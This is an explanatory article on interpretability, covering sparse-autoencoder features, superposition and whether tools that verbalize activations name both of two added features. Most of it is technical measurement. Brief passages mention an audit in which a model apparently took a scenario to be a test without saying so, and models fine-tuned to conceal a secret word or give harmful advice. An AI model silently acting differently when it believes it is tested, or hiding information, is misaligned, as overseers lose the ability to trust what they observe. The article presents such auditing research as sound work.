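# When two sparse-autoencoder features are added together: why a written description may name only one

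## Activations, features and the tools that describe them

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Later layers receive only the activations, so anything the model has computed about the text by then, such as that it is in French or that the line has to end on a rhyme, must be encoded in them.

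An activation is a list of a few thousand numbers that means nothing to a person reading it. Interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, has built tools to translate activations. In the newest ones, a second language model takes in the activation and describes its contents in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report using such descriptions in the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, where they pointed to cases in which the model took a scenario to be a test without mentioning it.

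An auditor who relies on a description of an activation needs to know what it may have left out. This is hard to check for a natural activation because nobody has a list of its contents. It is easier for a vector that a researcher has made by adding two known features, because the researcher can see when one of them is missing from the description.

### From neurons to directions

The neuron was the first candidate for an ingredient. Inside each layer, a small network computes an intermediate vector. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one entry of that vector, and the neuron fires when its value is positive. Some neurons stand for one thing, but in language models this seems to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds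 to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and a single label describes it poorly. Feldhus and Kopf report that a team had GPT-4 describe every neuron of the older model GPT-2 XL, then checked how well a language model could predict each neuron's behaviour from its description alone. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is the maximum.

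The alternative is to look at directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and on the *linear representation hypothesis* each concept that the model tracks has a direction of its own. That direction is a *feature*. When several concepts are present at once, the activation is their sum, each direction scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

h = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

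Here h is the activation, fᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its amount. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) put this picture in the form that most later work adopted. It gives the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction.

The amounts are *sparse*, meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any one token. A sentence about tax law is rarely also about goalkeepers, so only a few of the many possible features enter the sum. The hypothesis is less secure than its wide use suggests. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions of a feature without firmly committing to any, and researchers still dispute whether such directions are the model's real units.

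### Three directions in two dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In the simple toy network studied in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), feature directions can stay perpendicular while the network represents no more features than it has dimensions. Past that number, they have to overlap. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a single decoder can still read each feature's value back to within a stated tolerance.

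The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Take a plane and put three arrows of length 1 in it, 120 degrees apart:

- f₁ = (1, 0)
- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The simplest way to measure how much of a feature an activation contains is to take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Suppose only the first feature is present, in the amount 1, so that h = f₁. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, while the true amounts are 1, 0 and 0. The two false readings are *interference*, the trace that one feature leaves on another's direction because the two are not perpendicular. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses these cross terms to measure the distortion that comes with the extra capacity. In this example the interference does no harm, because ReLU, a common network operation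 that sets negative values to zero, recovers the true amounts exactly.

Two features are harder to read at once. With h = f₁ + f₂ the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU keeps the correct pair, but at half strength. With h = f₁ + 0.4·f₂ the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so ReLU sets the second feature to zero, even though h lies 23 degrees away from f₁. In this arrangement, the simple readout loses any second feature with less than half the weight of the first, though a better decoder can still recover it. A component can therefore be present in a vector but absent from what a particular method reads off it, even in two dimensions with no language model involved.

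Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements without anyone building them in. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists triangles and pentagons among the shapes the directions form, and says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But in thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be almost perpendicular, and the cross terms can be far smaller than the triangle's 0.5.

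### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy network the experimenter chooses the features. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and someone has to estimate them from activations. The usual instrument is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues brought it to wide notice. In slightly simplified notation it consists of two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

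z = ReLU(E(h − h₀) + c)

ĥ = h₀ + Dz = h₀ + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset h₀ from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix E, adds a second offset c and sets negative values to zero. What comes out, z, is the *sparse code*: one number per dictionary entry, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix D and puts the offset back, which gives ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

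L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the total activity in the code, which pushes the SAE to use few features, and the constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The loss doesn't reward interpretability, so if the features turn out to be interpretable, that is a finding about the activations and the method. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The SAEs that Google DeepMind has since released for its Gemma 3 models include dictionaries of about 262,000 entries.

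Each column of D is one feature's *decoder direction*, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when that feature is active. The encoder has separate weights for each feature, which determine when it fires and may point in a different direction. Researchers use "adding a feature to an activation" to mean adding its decoder direction.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists three pairs of features from a Gemma 3 dictionary with closely related meanings, such as "lessons learned" and "lessons". The cosines between their decoder directions, which equal the dot products for directions of length 1, are 0.002, 0.09 and 0.18. Three hand-picked pairs are too few to show how much decoder directions overlap in general. With the largest of these cosines, the readings for the earlier sum, f₁ + 0.4·f₂, are about 1.07 and 0.58. Interference at this level raises the weaker feature's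 reading a little above 0.4 and does not come close to hiding the feature.

### How a feature gets its label

A decoder direction does not come with a name. The standard way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages in which the feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model what they have in common. EleutherAI, a research group, published an open-source pipeline for this in July 2024. The pipeline marks the tokens on which the feature fires and shows the passages to the labelling model. In its worked example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which all come from idioms.

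EleutherAI found that labels written only from a feature's top examples are too narrow, and that sampling from across the feature's whole range of activity works better. The group also describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Other features can be understood only by their effect on the output. One in the group's tests fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks, which suggests no concept, but it makes "she", "her" and "herself" more likely as the next word.

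Meng and colleagues checked how often published labels are accurate. They drew 200 features at random from a dictionary for the largest Gemma 3 model and compared the passages that activated each one most strongly with its label on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. For 155 of the features, the passages had no coherent pattern to label. The label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, or 11.5% of the full sample. The check covered one layer of one model and was judged by hand, and the share may well be higher elsewhere. Wrong labels are a problem for any study of omissions, because if the label on f₂ is wrong, a description that reports f₂ correctly will seem to have left it out.

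### Readers that write text

A *description-based reader* is any system that takes an activation or a direction and returns text about what it contains. Most of them insert the activation into a language model's prompt. A language model first looks up a vector for each token in its prompt, called the token's *embedding*, and computes everything else from those vectors. The experimenter writes a prompt that asks for a description and contains one placeholder token, then replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual. Every word of the answer can depend on the inserted vector, which is the only part of the prompt that changes from one case to the next.

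Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt the model to explain a vector, placed between two tags, in four or five snippets of text. They first scale the vector to a standard length, then multiply it by a constant much larger than a normal embedding would need. They suspect, though they have not studied this closely, that a large vector passes through the early layers mostly unchanged and reaches the depth at which the model's weights can use it.

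Other designs add the vector where this one substitutes it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a question mark as the placeholder and, at an early layer, add the vector v to whatever the model already holds there:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction scales v to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ then gives it the same length as h, the vector it is added to. An earlier attempt to replace h outright made activations grow excessively during training. Meng and colleagues insert their vector deeper in the model, at the last four tokens of the prompt, and scale it to a fifth of the length of the activation there. Above a certain minimum, the vector's length hardly matters. Raising it from a tenth of the activation's length to the full length changed their accuracy by a few points at most, but cutting it to a hundredth reduced agreement with the reference labels on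 one test set from 52% to 19%.

All these schemes discard the length of the incoming vector, so when two features are added together, only the ratio of their weights can affect the text.

Four kinds of tool differ in what stands between the vector and the words:

- **A list of SAE labels.** The SAE's encoder turns the activation into a sparse code, and a program prints the stored label of each feature that is active. No model composes anything, so two active features give two entries. Here length does matter, because a feature too weak to clear the encoder's threshold produces no entry.
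- **A verbalizer trained on SAE directions.** SAEVerbalizer, the system of Meng and colleagues, takes one decoder direction and writes a phrase of at most 15 tokens. Its training data were up to 48,000 pairs, each a single direction with a single label that had passed a quality check.
- **An activation oracle.** This is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input, such as whether the text it came from had a positive tone. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, which covered instructions given to the model, yes-or-no classification and the guessing of nearby text.
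- **A natural language autoencoder (NLA).** It pairs two language models: a *verbalizer* turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, with no question asked, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards texts from which the reconstructor gets close to the original.

These differences matter when a description omits a concept. An activation oracle may leave a concept out of a summary but still confirm it when asked directly, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a direct question also gives the oracle something to guess from. With an NLA, the reader has only the text the verbalizer produced.

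### The question in its exact form

Let f₁ and f₂ be the decoder directions of two features with trustworthy labels, such as "coffee and its contexts" and "deadlines and timeframes", which both occur in the Gemma 3 dictionary. For positive weights a and b, the *mixed vector* is h = a·f₁ + b·f₂. The component with the larger weight is the *dominant* concept, and the other is the *subordinate* concept. If the weights are equal, the dominant concept is the one that the reader tends to name.

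A bare sum of two feature directions is artificial, because a natural activation also contains the offset h₀, many other features and whatever the SAE failed to capture. NLAs and activation oracles are trained on natural activations, so such a sum is unlike their training data. Karvonen and colleagues tried SAE features as extra training data but left them out after mixed results. SAEVerbalizer was trained on bare directions, but only one at a time.

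We also need a standard for what counts as naming a feature. Meng and colleagues use a language model to compare the generated text with the reference label, and it accepts synonyms, strong overlap and cases in which one concept includes the other. By that rule, "drinks" would probably count as naming coffee. A stricter judge would find more omissions in the same texts, so the standard has to stay fixed across every comparison of weights or readers. We can then ask whether the text describing h = a·f₁ + b·f₂ names both f₁ and f₂.

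## What readers report when two features are added together

No known published work has measured readers naming only one of two added features. The failure is so far an informal observation, and the model, layer, weights, number of pairs and failure rate are unknown. The word "subordinate" is also ambiguous in such an account, because it could mean the narrower of two categories, as "poodle" is subordinate to "dog". In that sense, a text that mentions only dogs has arguably left nothing out.

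Researchers have published several neighbouring experiments. The closest one, on pairs of SAE directions, shows the opposite result.

### Seven successful pairs

Meng and colleagues tried joint injection as a case study for SAEVerbalizer. To build the verbalizer, they froze the largest Gemma 3 model up to layer 16, where the directions are injected, and trained the layers after it. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is an expert in concept interpretation and that there is an intervention on its hidden states, then ask it to complete the sentence "The target concept is:", which calls for one concept.

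For the joint test they injected two directions with equal coefficients. The coefficients added up to 0.2, the usual strength for a single direction. So each direction went in at 0.1, and two perpendicular directions would have a combined strength of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The texts were these:

| First direction alone | Second direction alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| coffee and its contexts | morning time | morning coffee |
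| love and enthusiasm | coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
| fragrant scents and aromas | coffee and its contexts | coffee and its aroma |
| river names and descriptions | overflowing | river overflow |
| exhaustion and fatigue | deadlines and timeframes | deadlines and exhaustion |
| symptoms of conditions | assessment and assessment tools | assessment and symptom |
| firmware updates and security | version numbers | software version numbers |

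Both concepts appear clearly in the first six rows. The last row is borderline because it keeps "version numbers" but reduces "firmware updates and security" to "software". Whether it passes depends on how strictly a judge treats the omission of updates and security.

A verbalizer trained on single directions can therefore name two at once, but these examples don't show how often it does. Meng and colleagues selected them and give no count of the pairs they tried. Three of the seven involve the same coffee feature. Even if the seven had been drawn at random, success on all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 35%. Most of the pairs also go together in ordinary life, so English already has a phrase for the combination. And because all the weights were equal, the test doesn't show whether the verbalizer would name a concept with a smaller weight.

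### How often readers name one direction

A reader that often fails on single directions will fail on pairs too, whether or not mixing does any harm. Meng and colleagues measured their verbalizer on features that it had not seen in training, with three test sets for each SAE:

- 1,000 features that met the quality standard for training data, where the best verbalizer agreed with the label 52.3% of the time;
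- 1,000 features that met a stricter standard, where it agreed 56.1% of the time;
- 200 features that met the stricter standard and came from the low-numbered end of the dictionary, which the SAE's training method favours, where it agreed 80.5% of the time.

The same model without the extra training scored between 1% and 3%. Training on 1,500 labelled directions raised its scores to 36%, 41% and 74% on the three sets. The layer mattered a great deal. A verbalizer for layer 53 of the same model, trained on half as many examples as the best one, scored 27%, 25% and 52%. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the random variation between runs is unknown.

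Suppose a reader names each of two features independently, and adding them together doesn't change how often it names either one. If it names each feature 56.1% of the time, it would name both in 31% of cases (0.561²). At 80.5% per feature, it would name both in 65%. For random pairs from these test sets, at least one concept would therefore be missing from 69% or 35% of the texts, even if mixing had no effect. A failure rate for pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reader names each feature alone.

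Other readers do reasonably well on single directions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to describe features from its own SAEs, inserting each feature's direction in place of a token's embedding. A language model graded how closely the descriptions of 1,550 held-out features matched their reference labels, and the average grade was 76 out of 100. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59. Llama without the fine-tuning scored 40, even when only the best of five attempts at different injection strengths counted.

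Li and colleagues also tested vectors that contain more than one feature, but their main experiments did not add two chosen directions together. They used whole activations from ordinary text, and differences between the activations for two versions of a factual sentence. These vectors have no reference label, so a second language model, the *simulator*, is given the description and predicts how strongly the vector will align with the activations at each token of some sample text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual alignment, multiplied by 100. The fine-tuned Llama scored 50 on whole activations and 32 on differences. Copying the nearest feature's label, which can describe only one known feature, scored 39 and 19, respectively.

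A score of this kind is poorly suited to catching omissions, as we can see by applying it to a mixed vector. The alignment of h = a·f₁ + b·f₂ with some activation x is

x·h = a(x·f₁) + b(x·f₂)

Assume that the two products x·f₁ and x·f₂ vary independently across the sample text and by the same amount. A description that names only f₁ lets the simulator predict the first term and nothing of the second. Even with a perfect simulator, the correlation is then

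a / √(a² + b²)

This is 0.71 when the weights are equal and 0.93 when b's weight is 0.4 times a's, so a text that never mentions the weaker concept can still score 93% of the maximum. A researcher who relied on this score could miss the failure.

NLA verbalizers are a harder case because they are trained on whole activations. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Neuronpedia blog post, report that they passed SAE directions to the unmodified Gemma NLA verbalizer and got passable explanations for some of them. They call the test "super unscientific", say they have no idea why it sometimes works, and give no success rate.

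Lin and Chanin also gave a feature's label to the NLA's reconstructor and compared the result with the SAE direction. The match was almost always very bad. They suspect this approach has a conceptual error, and think that something has to bring the direction closer to where the model's activations lie. Comparing the verbalizer's text with the label worked better, particularly when they kept only the last paragraph of the text. The released verbalizers tend to write two paragraphs about the wider context and then one about the token itself.

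### Adding an average activation

An informal online experiment from 2026 tested a way to bring an SAE direction closer to ordinary activations. The experimenter took 45 features of Qwen2.5-7B, on subjects such as war, music and cooking, and had two NLA verbalizers describe each one, the first trained for Qwen and the second for Gemma-3-27B. Because the two models have different activation spaces, the experimenter fitted a linear map from Qwen's to Gemma's using a thousand Wikipedia sentences, with a fifth of them held back for testing. On the held-back sentences, the mapped activations had an average cosine of 0.868 with the real Gemma activations.

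The score measures how well the Gemma text for a feature matches the Qwen text for the same feature. A small language model converts each text into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar their texts are. The experimenter took the similarity between the two texts for one feature and subtracted the average similarity between that Gemma text and the Qwen texts for all the other features. This removes similarity that comes only from the verbalizers' usual format. A score of zero means that the Gemma text matches the Qwen text for its own feature no better than it matches the others on average.

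The mapped directions alone scored +0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.207). The experimenter then mixed each direction with a "background" vector, the average of Gemma's activations at the last token of 100 sentences in several languages, and rescaled the result. The score rose to +0.209 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.257). The Gemma verbalizer frequently described the final token as "e.g." when given a bare direction, but usually wrote something closer to the feature's label when the background was mixed in.

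So adding a second vector does not always hurt, and it may help, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The two intervals overlap, and the gain of 0.046 would have a standard error of about 0.033 if the two sets of scores were independent. Because both sets come from the same 45 features, it would be better to compare the scores feature by feature, which might or might not support a gain.

The background vector also differs from a second feature in that it stands for no concept, so the reader isn't expected to name it. A reader could do well on this test by ignoring the background entirely, but the same habit would make it fail when two features are added together.

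One of the features changed its meaning in the move from Qwen's space to Gemma's. Its Neuronpedia label is "food and recipes", but the Gemma texts were about preparing mushrooms. Mixing may therefore have had nothing to do with the change. The change would not show up in a count of named and omitted concepts, because a judge who accepts a narrower concept as a match, as Meng and colleagues' judge does, would mark the mushrooms as correct.

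### Sums of word activations

The largest published test of sums uses whole activations for single words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave them the arithmetic of the classic word analogies. Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, so they would compute

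h = h(France) + h(Rome) − h(Paris)

and look for "Italy" in the text. Each term is the activation that the model computes for a prompt containing that word. They did this for 30,176 combinations built from 905 words, and sampled four texts for each vector. A word counted as named only if it appeared in the text as a whole word.

With activations taken at the word itself, the texts contained the answer ("Italy") 80–87% of the time, depending on the model. The first added word ("France") appeared in 27–34% of texts and the second ("Rome") in 45–78%. The subtracted word almost never appeared. At most about a third of the texts contained both added words, since the first appeared in no more than 34%.

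Most of these many apparent omissions probably aren't real ones. Subtracting Paris from France removes much of what is specifically French and leaves roughly the idea of a country. Adding Rome to that gives Italy, so the text is right not to mention France. "Italy" also arguably covers both remaining ingredients, just as "love of coffee" covers love and coffee, although a search for the exact words counts both as missing.

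The verbalizer responds to the combination, at least at this token, so the high rate for the answer is not simply due to drifting from "Rome" to "Italy" while writing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that 91–95% of the texts containing neither of the added words named the answer. In analogies where the activation for the second added word alone never led the verbalizer to the answer, the combined vector still produced it in 77–82% of texts. The results were less clear at later tokens in the prompt. At one of them, the rate for the answer fell to 54% with the smallest model, and at another, no model named any of the words.

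The analogy formula also differs from a sum of SAE directions in how it treats the component that all of a model's activations share. The formula adds this component twice and subtracts it once, leaving one copy, while a sum of two decoder directions has none. Success with the analogy formula therefore does not carry over directly to SAE features.

Repeating the experiment without the subtraction, on pairs of unrelated words such as "Rome" and "bicycle", would settle the matter, but the paper does not include this test.

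### A secret word and its concealment

An experiment in the same paper comes closer to the informal observation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned from four original models to conceal a secret word, with 20 different words for each original. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token and gave the difference to the verbalizer. Fine-tuning has taught such a model at least two things, the word and the habit of hiding it. The researchers counted separately how often the verbalizer's texts contained the secret word and how often they contained words about concealment, such as "hint" or "secret".

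The texts revealed the word and mentioned concealment, but mostly at different tokens. In three of the four models, tokens whose texts revealed the word tended not to have texts that mentioned concealment, and vice versa. In the fourth, Gemma-3-12B, both were concentrated at the same token. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest a possible explanation: the texts are short, and a concept that dominates the vector may "crowd out" the other.

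They did not test this, and a simpler explanation is possible. Activations differ between tokens, so the vector at one token may hold the word and the vector at another the concealment, and each description may be accurate. We can only show that a description left something out if we know that both contents were in the same vector. A language model wrote the list of concealment vocabulary, which adds some further uncertainty.

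A later experiment in the paper avoids part of this problem. The researchers continued training two of the NLAs and gave a bonus whenever a text contained the right word, which was the secret word for the concealing models and the answer for the analogies. On secret words not used in training, the Qwen verbalizer's success rate rose by 26 percentage points on average. Its use of concealment vocabulary fell by 9 points on average, and by 56 at one token. The vectors from the test models were the same before and after, so the change was in the verbalizer. The Gemma-3-12B verbalizer's success on secret words rose by 4 points and its use of concealment vocabulary rose by 9, so naming one concept came at the expense of the other only in the Qwen verbalizer.

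### What a proper experiment would control

The missing experiment would be easy to run, since it needs only a verbalizer and a dictionary of directions. The hard part is designing it so that the failure rate is interpretable.

A test of added features has to begin with features whose labels are right. In the forum post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a language model labelled 40 random features from layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, first from the five passages that activated each feature most and then from NLA texts about those passages. Another model used the labels to tell activating passages from others, and did hardly better than chance with either kind of label. One label mentioned the print-on-demand site Redbubble, which fitted the top three passages, but a passage further down was a release note for a bug fix and another was about an Indian bandit. The test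 passages all ranked below the ones used to write the labels, which made the task harder, and the author concedes that the split was inadequate. An experimenter should keep only features that have a consistent pattern of activity and that the reader names correctly when it gets them alone.

Tests should vary the two features' weights from equal to one being a small fraction of the other, and each feature should have the larger weight in turn. Suppose the description of a coffee feature added to a deadlines feature mentions only coffee. If it still mentions only coffee when the deadlines feature has the larger weight, the weights are not the cause, and coffee is the easier concept for this reader to name. Tests that use only equal weights cannot distinguish these two explanations.

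A description may also omit the subordinate concept because its direction is too weak to read. At a total strength of 0.2 and a ratio of twenty to one, the subordinate direction enters SAEVerbalizer at about 0.01. Meng and colleagues found that even single directions are hard to read at that strength, but they retrained the verbalizer for every strength they tested, so their figures don't measure how well the standard one reads a weak direction. To test this, one can inject the subordinate direction alone at the strength it has in the mixture. This doesn't work with NLA verbalizers, because they rescale whatever they receive. With those, one can mix the subordinate direction with a meaningless vector at the dominant direction's weight and see whether the description still omits the concept. If it does, dilution is enough to explain the omission, without any effect from the other concept.

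The pairs should vary in how similar their two concepts are, both in meaning and in the cosine between their directions. Both measures are needed because features with nearly the same meaning can have almost perpendicular directions, as the pairs from Meng and colleagues show. Nested pairs like "dog" and "poodle" are best left out, because no judge can tell whether a text about dogs has omitted the poodle. Pairs that merge into a stock phrase should be scored separately from the rest.

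The result also depends on how many texts are sampled from each vector. Meng and colleagues generated one text per vector, always taking the most probable next token. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sampled four and reported both the share of all texts that contain a word and the share of vectors for which at least one text does. If a reader mentions the subordinate concept in 30% of its texts, and the texts are independent, then 70% of single texts omit it, but all four texts omit it in only 24% of sets of four. Both figures are legitimate, but the per-text figure is the relevant one for an auditor who reads just one description. The margin of error depends on the number of pairs. With 200 pairs and a failure rate near 30%, it is about 6 percentage points either way.

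The judge may be the hardest part to get right. Meng and colleagues used one instructed to accept any "strong direct logical/contextual association" between text and label, which is reasonable for single features but lenient for pairs. A text about "daily routines" might count as a match for both coffee and deadlines. To guard against this, a study can ask the same judge about decoys, which are features not in the vector, and measure how often it finds them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar check on their secret words. The verbalizers mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret word was, so their success on those two words is weak evidence that they can detect them.

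A judge can also be too strict. In a separate test on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed that NLA texts usually open with a passage's genre and format and mention its subject only in passing. The language model that graded the texts treated the repeated descriptions of format as the main finding and mostly missed the harmful behaviour. Such a judge would record a subordinate concept as omitted even though the verbalizer had briefly mentioned it.

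## The case that both features can still be recovered

Suppose a reader receives the sum of a coffee direction and a deadlines direction, and its text mentions only coffee. The deadlines component may still be in the vector at its original strength, where a short program could find it. Let f₁ and f₂ have length 1, and let c be the cosine between them. The dot products of h = a·f₁ + b·f₂ with the two directions are

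r₁ = a + c·b

r₂ = b + c·a

and solving for the second weight gives

b = (r₂ − c·r₁) / (1 − c²)

Anyone who knows which two directions were added can recover both weights exactly from the sum, unless the directions lie on the same line.

With a natural activation, nobody knows in advance which directions were added together. A dictionary of 65,536 entries contains about 2.1 billion pairs, and some other pair might add up to the same vector. The vector would then be ambiguous, and naming the wrong concepts would not be the reader's fault.

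### When only one short list fits

Researchers in signal processing settled much of this question two decades ago. The main result goes back to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, and Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) review it in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two different directions in the dictionary. If a vector is a weighted sum of k directions, and

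k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then no other combination of k or fewer directions produces the same vector.

To prove this, suppose two different lists of at most k directions gave the same vector. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves at most 2k directions whose weighted sum is zero. Let w be the largest remaining weight, ignoring sign. The dot product of this zero sum with the direction weighted by w must also be zero. It consists of w plus at most 2k − 1 other terms, each no larger than μ times w. Those terms can cancel w only if (2k − 1)·μ is at least 1, but it is less than 1 when k is below the bound, so two different lists can't give the same vector.

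For a sum of two features, the theorem requires μ to be below 1/3. The triangle of three arrows from the first section fails this condition because its cosines are −0.5, and their absolute value is above 1/3. In that triangle f₁ + f₂ = −f₃, so one direction with a negative weight gives the same vector as the sum of two. An SAE could not give that answer because its amounts are never negative, but the theorem must rule it out because it allows weights of either sign.

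The value of μ depends on the dictionary. A common simplification is to treat the directions as random, meaning independent and equally likely to point any way. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The most extreme of the 2.1 billion pairs should lie a little over six standard deviations from zero, which puts μ at about 0.10. The bound is then about 5.5, so it covers any combination of up to five directions.

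Five features is a small number, since SAEs often use dozens for one activation. A better arrangement of the directions could extend the guarantee to 33 features at most, because no set of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions can have a μ below 0.015, according to a formula that Bruckstein and colleagues cite.

But the guarantee is overly cautious because it is based only on the worst pair in the dictionary. By a sharper criterion in the same review, no two different combinations of up to 2,048 random directions (half the number of dimensions) have the same sum. Finding the right combination from its sum is still hard. Trying every subset of the dictionary is infeasible beyond a few features, and the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case.

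### A weak feature in a crowd

If h = 1.0·f₁ + 0.3·f₂ and the cosine between the two directions is 0.02, a single round of dot products gives a reading of 0.3 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.32 on f₂. If the other 65,534 directions in the dictionary are random, a typical one gives a reading of about 0.016 in size, which is the length of h (1.05) divided by 64, and the largest should be about 0.07. The subordinate feature's reading is more than four times that, so it stands out clearly.

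Adding 50 more features from the dictionary, each with a weight of 1, raises the length of h to about 7.1, because the squared weights of nearly perpendicular features add up. The typical false reading rises with it to 7.1/64, or 0.11, and the largest is now about 0.5. The expected reading on f₂ is still 0.32, give or take 0.11, but about 140 unrelated directions can be expected to read higher than 0.32, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes f₂.

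An SAE's encoder is a one-step readout of this kind, so a list of SAE labels may omit f₂ even though the vector still contains it. Training can adjust the encoder's weights to reduce the interference.

### Finding the features one at a time

Looking more than once solves the problem in this example. The method is called *matching pursuit*, and Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, describes it in these steps:

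1. Take the dot product of the vector with every direction in the dictionary, and pick the direction with the largest result, ignoring sign.
2. Multiply that direction by its dot product and subtract it from the vector. What is left is the *residual*.
3. Repeat both steps on the residual until almost nothing is left.

For the two-feature vector, the first pass gives 1.006 for f₁ and 0.32 for f₂. The method picks f₁ and subtracts 1.006·f₁, leaving 0.3·f₂ − 0.006·f₁. The second pass gives 0.30 for f₂, and the largest false reading is about 0.02, so the method picks f₂. The weight for f₁ is slightly too high because the first reading included interference from f₂. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* corrects this by refitting the weights of all the chosen directions after every pick, which here gives exactly 1.0 and 0.3.

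The same procedure also works when 52 features are active at once. The 51 strong features each have a reading of about 1, well above the largest false reading of 0.5, so the method should pick them first. After it refits their weights and subtracts them, little is left except 0.3·f₂. The false readings fall to about 0.02 at most, which makes f₂ the clear next choice. The uniqueness bound gives no guarantee for 52 features, but with random directions the method should still find them all.

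This method even recovers the feature that the simple readout missed in the triangle. For h = f₁ + 0.4·f₂, the readings were 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. After subtracting 0.8·f₁, they are 0, 0.3 and −0.3. If only positive amounts are allowed, as in an SAE, the method picks f₂ next, and refitting gives the correct weights.

Tropp proved that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right directions whenever k is below the same bound, (1 + 1/μ)/2. The guarantee also holds for *basis pursuit*, which chooses the exact way of writing the vector that has the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. SAE training penalises the same total, but the encoder has to find a good answer in a single pass. Above the bound, picking one direction at a time can go badly wrong. Bruckstein and colleagues mention known cases in which a vector has a short description but this method returns one with as many terms as there are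 dimensions.

### An SAE that looks again

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into an SAE. Their MP-SAE replaces the one-step encoder with a loop that picks a feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the residual. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it does not refit the earlier weights, so each residual is exactly perpendicular only to the latest feature picked. They found that in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones too.

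The test used artificial data with 20 known features. Eleven were "parents", and three of these had three "children" each. A child could be active only together with its parent, and no more than one family was active at a time, so every input with an active child was a weighted sum of two features. The SAEs had to learn the features' directions from the inputs alone.

Two ordinary types of SAE learned child directions that tilted towards the parent. They still correctly identified which features were active, but underestimated the parent's amount whenever a child was active. A third type, designed for hierarchies, sometimes avoided this error but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE exactly recovered both the active features and their amounts when directions on the same level had cosines of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered them only partially, and at 0.9 every type did poorly.

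These results support the case for recovery, but the test was easy in an important way because it had 20 features in 20 dimensions, and therefore no superposition. It tested whether an SAE can separate features that occur together, but did not test whether an SAE can find two directions among tens of thousands.

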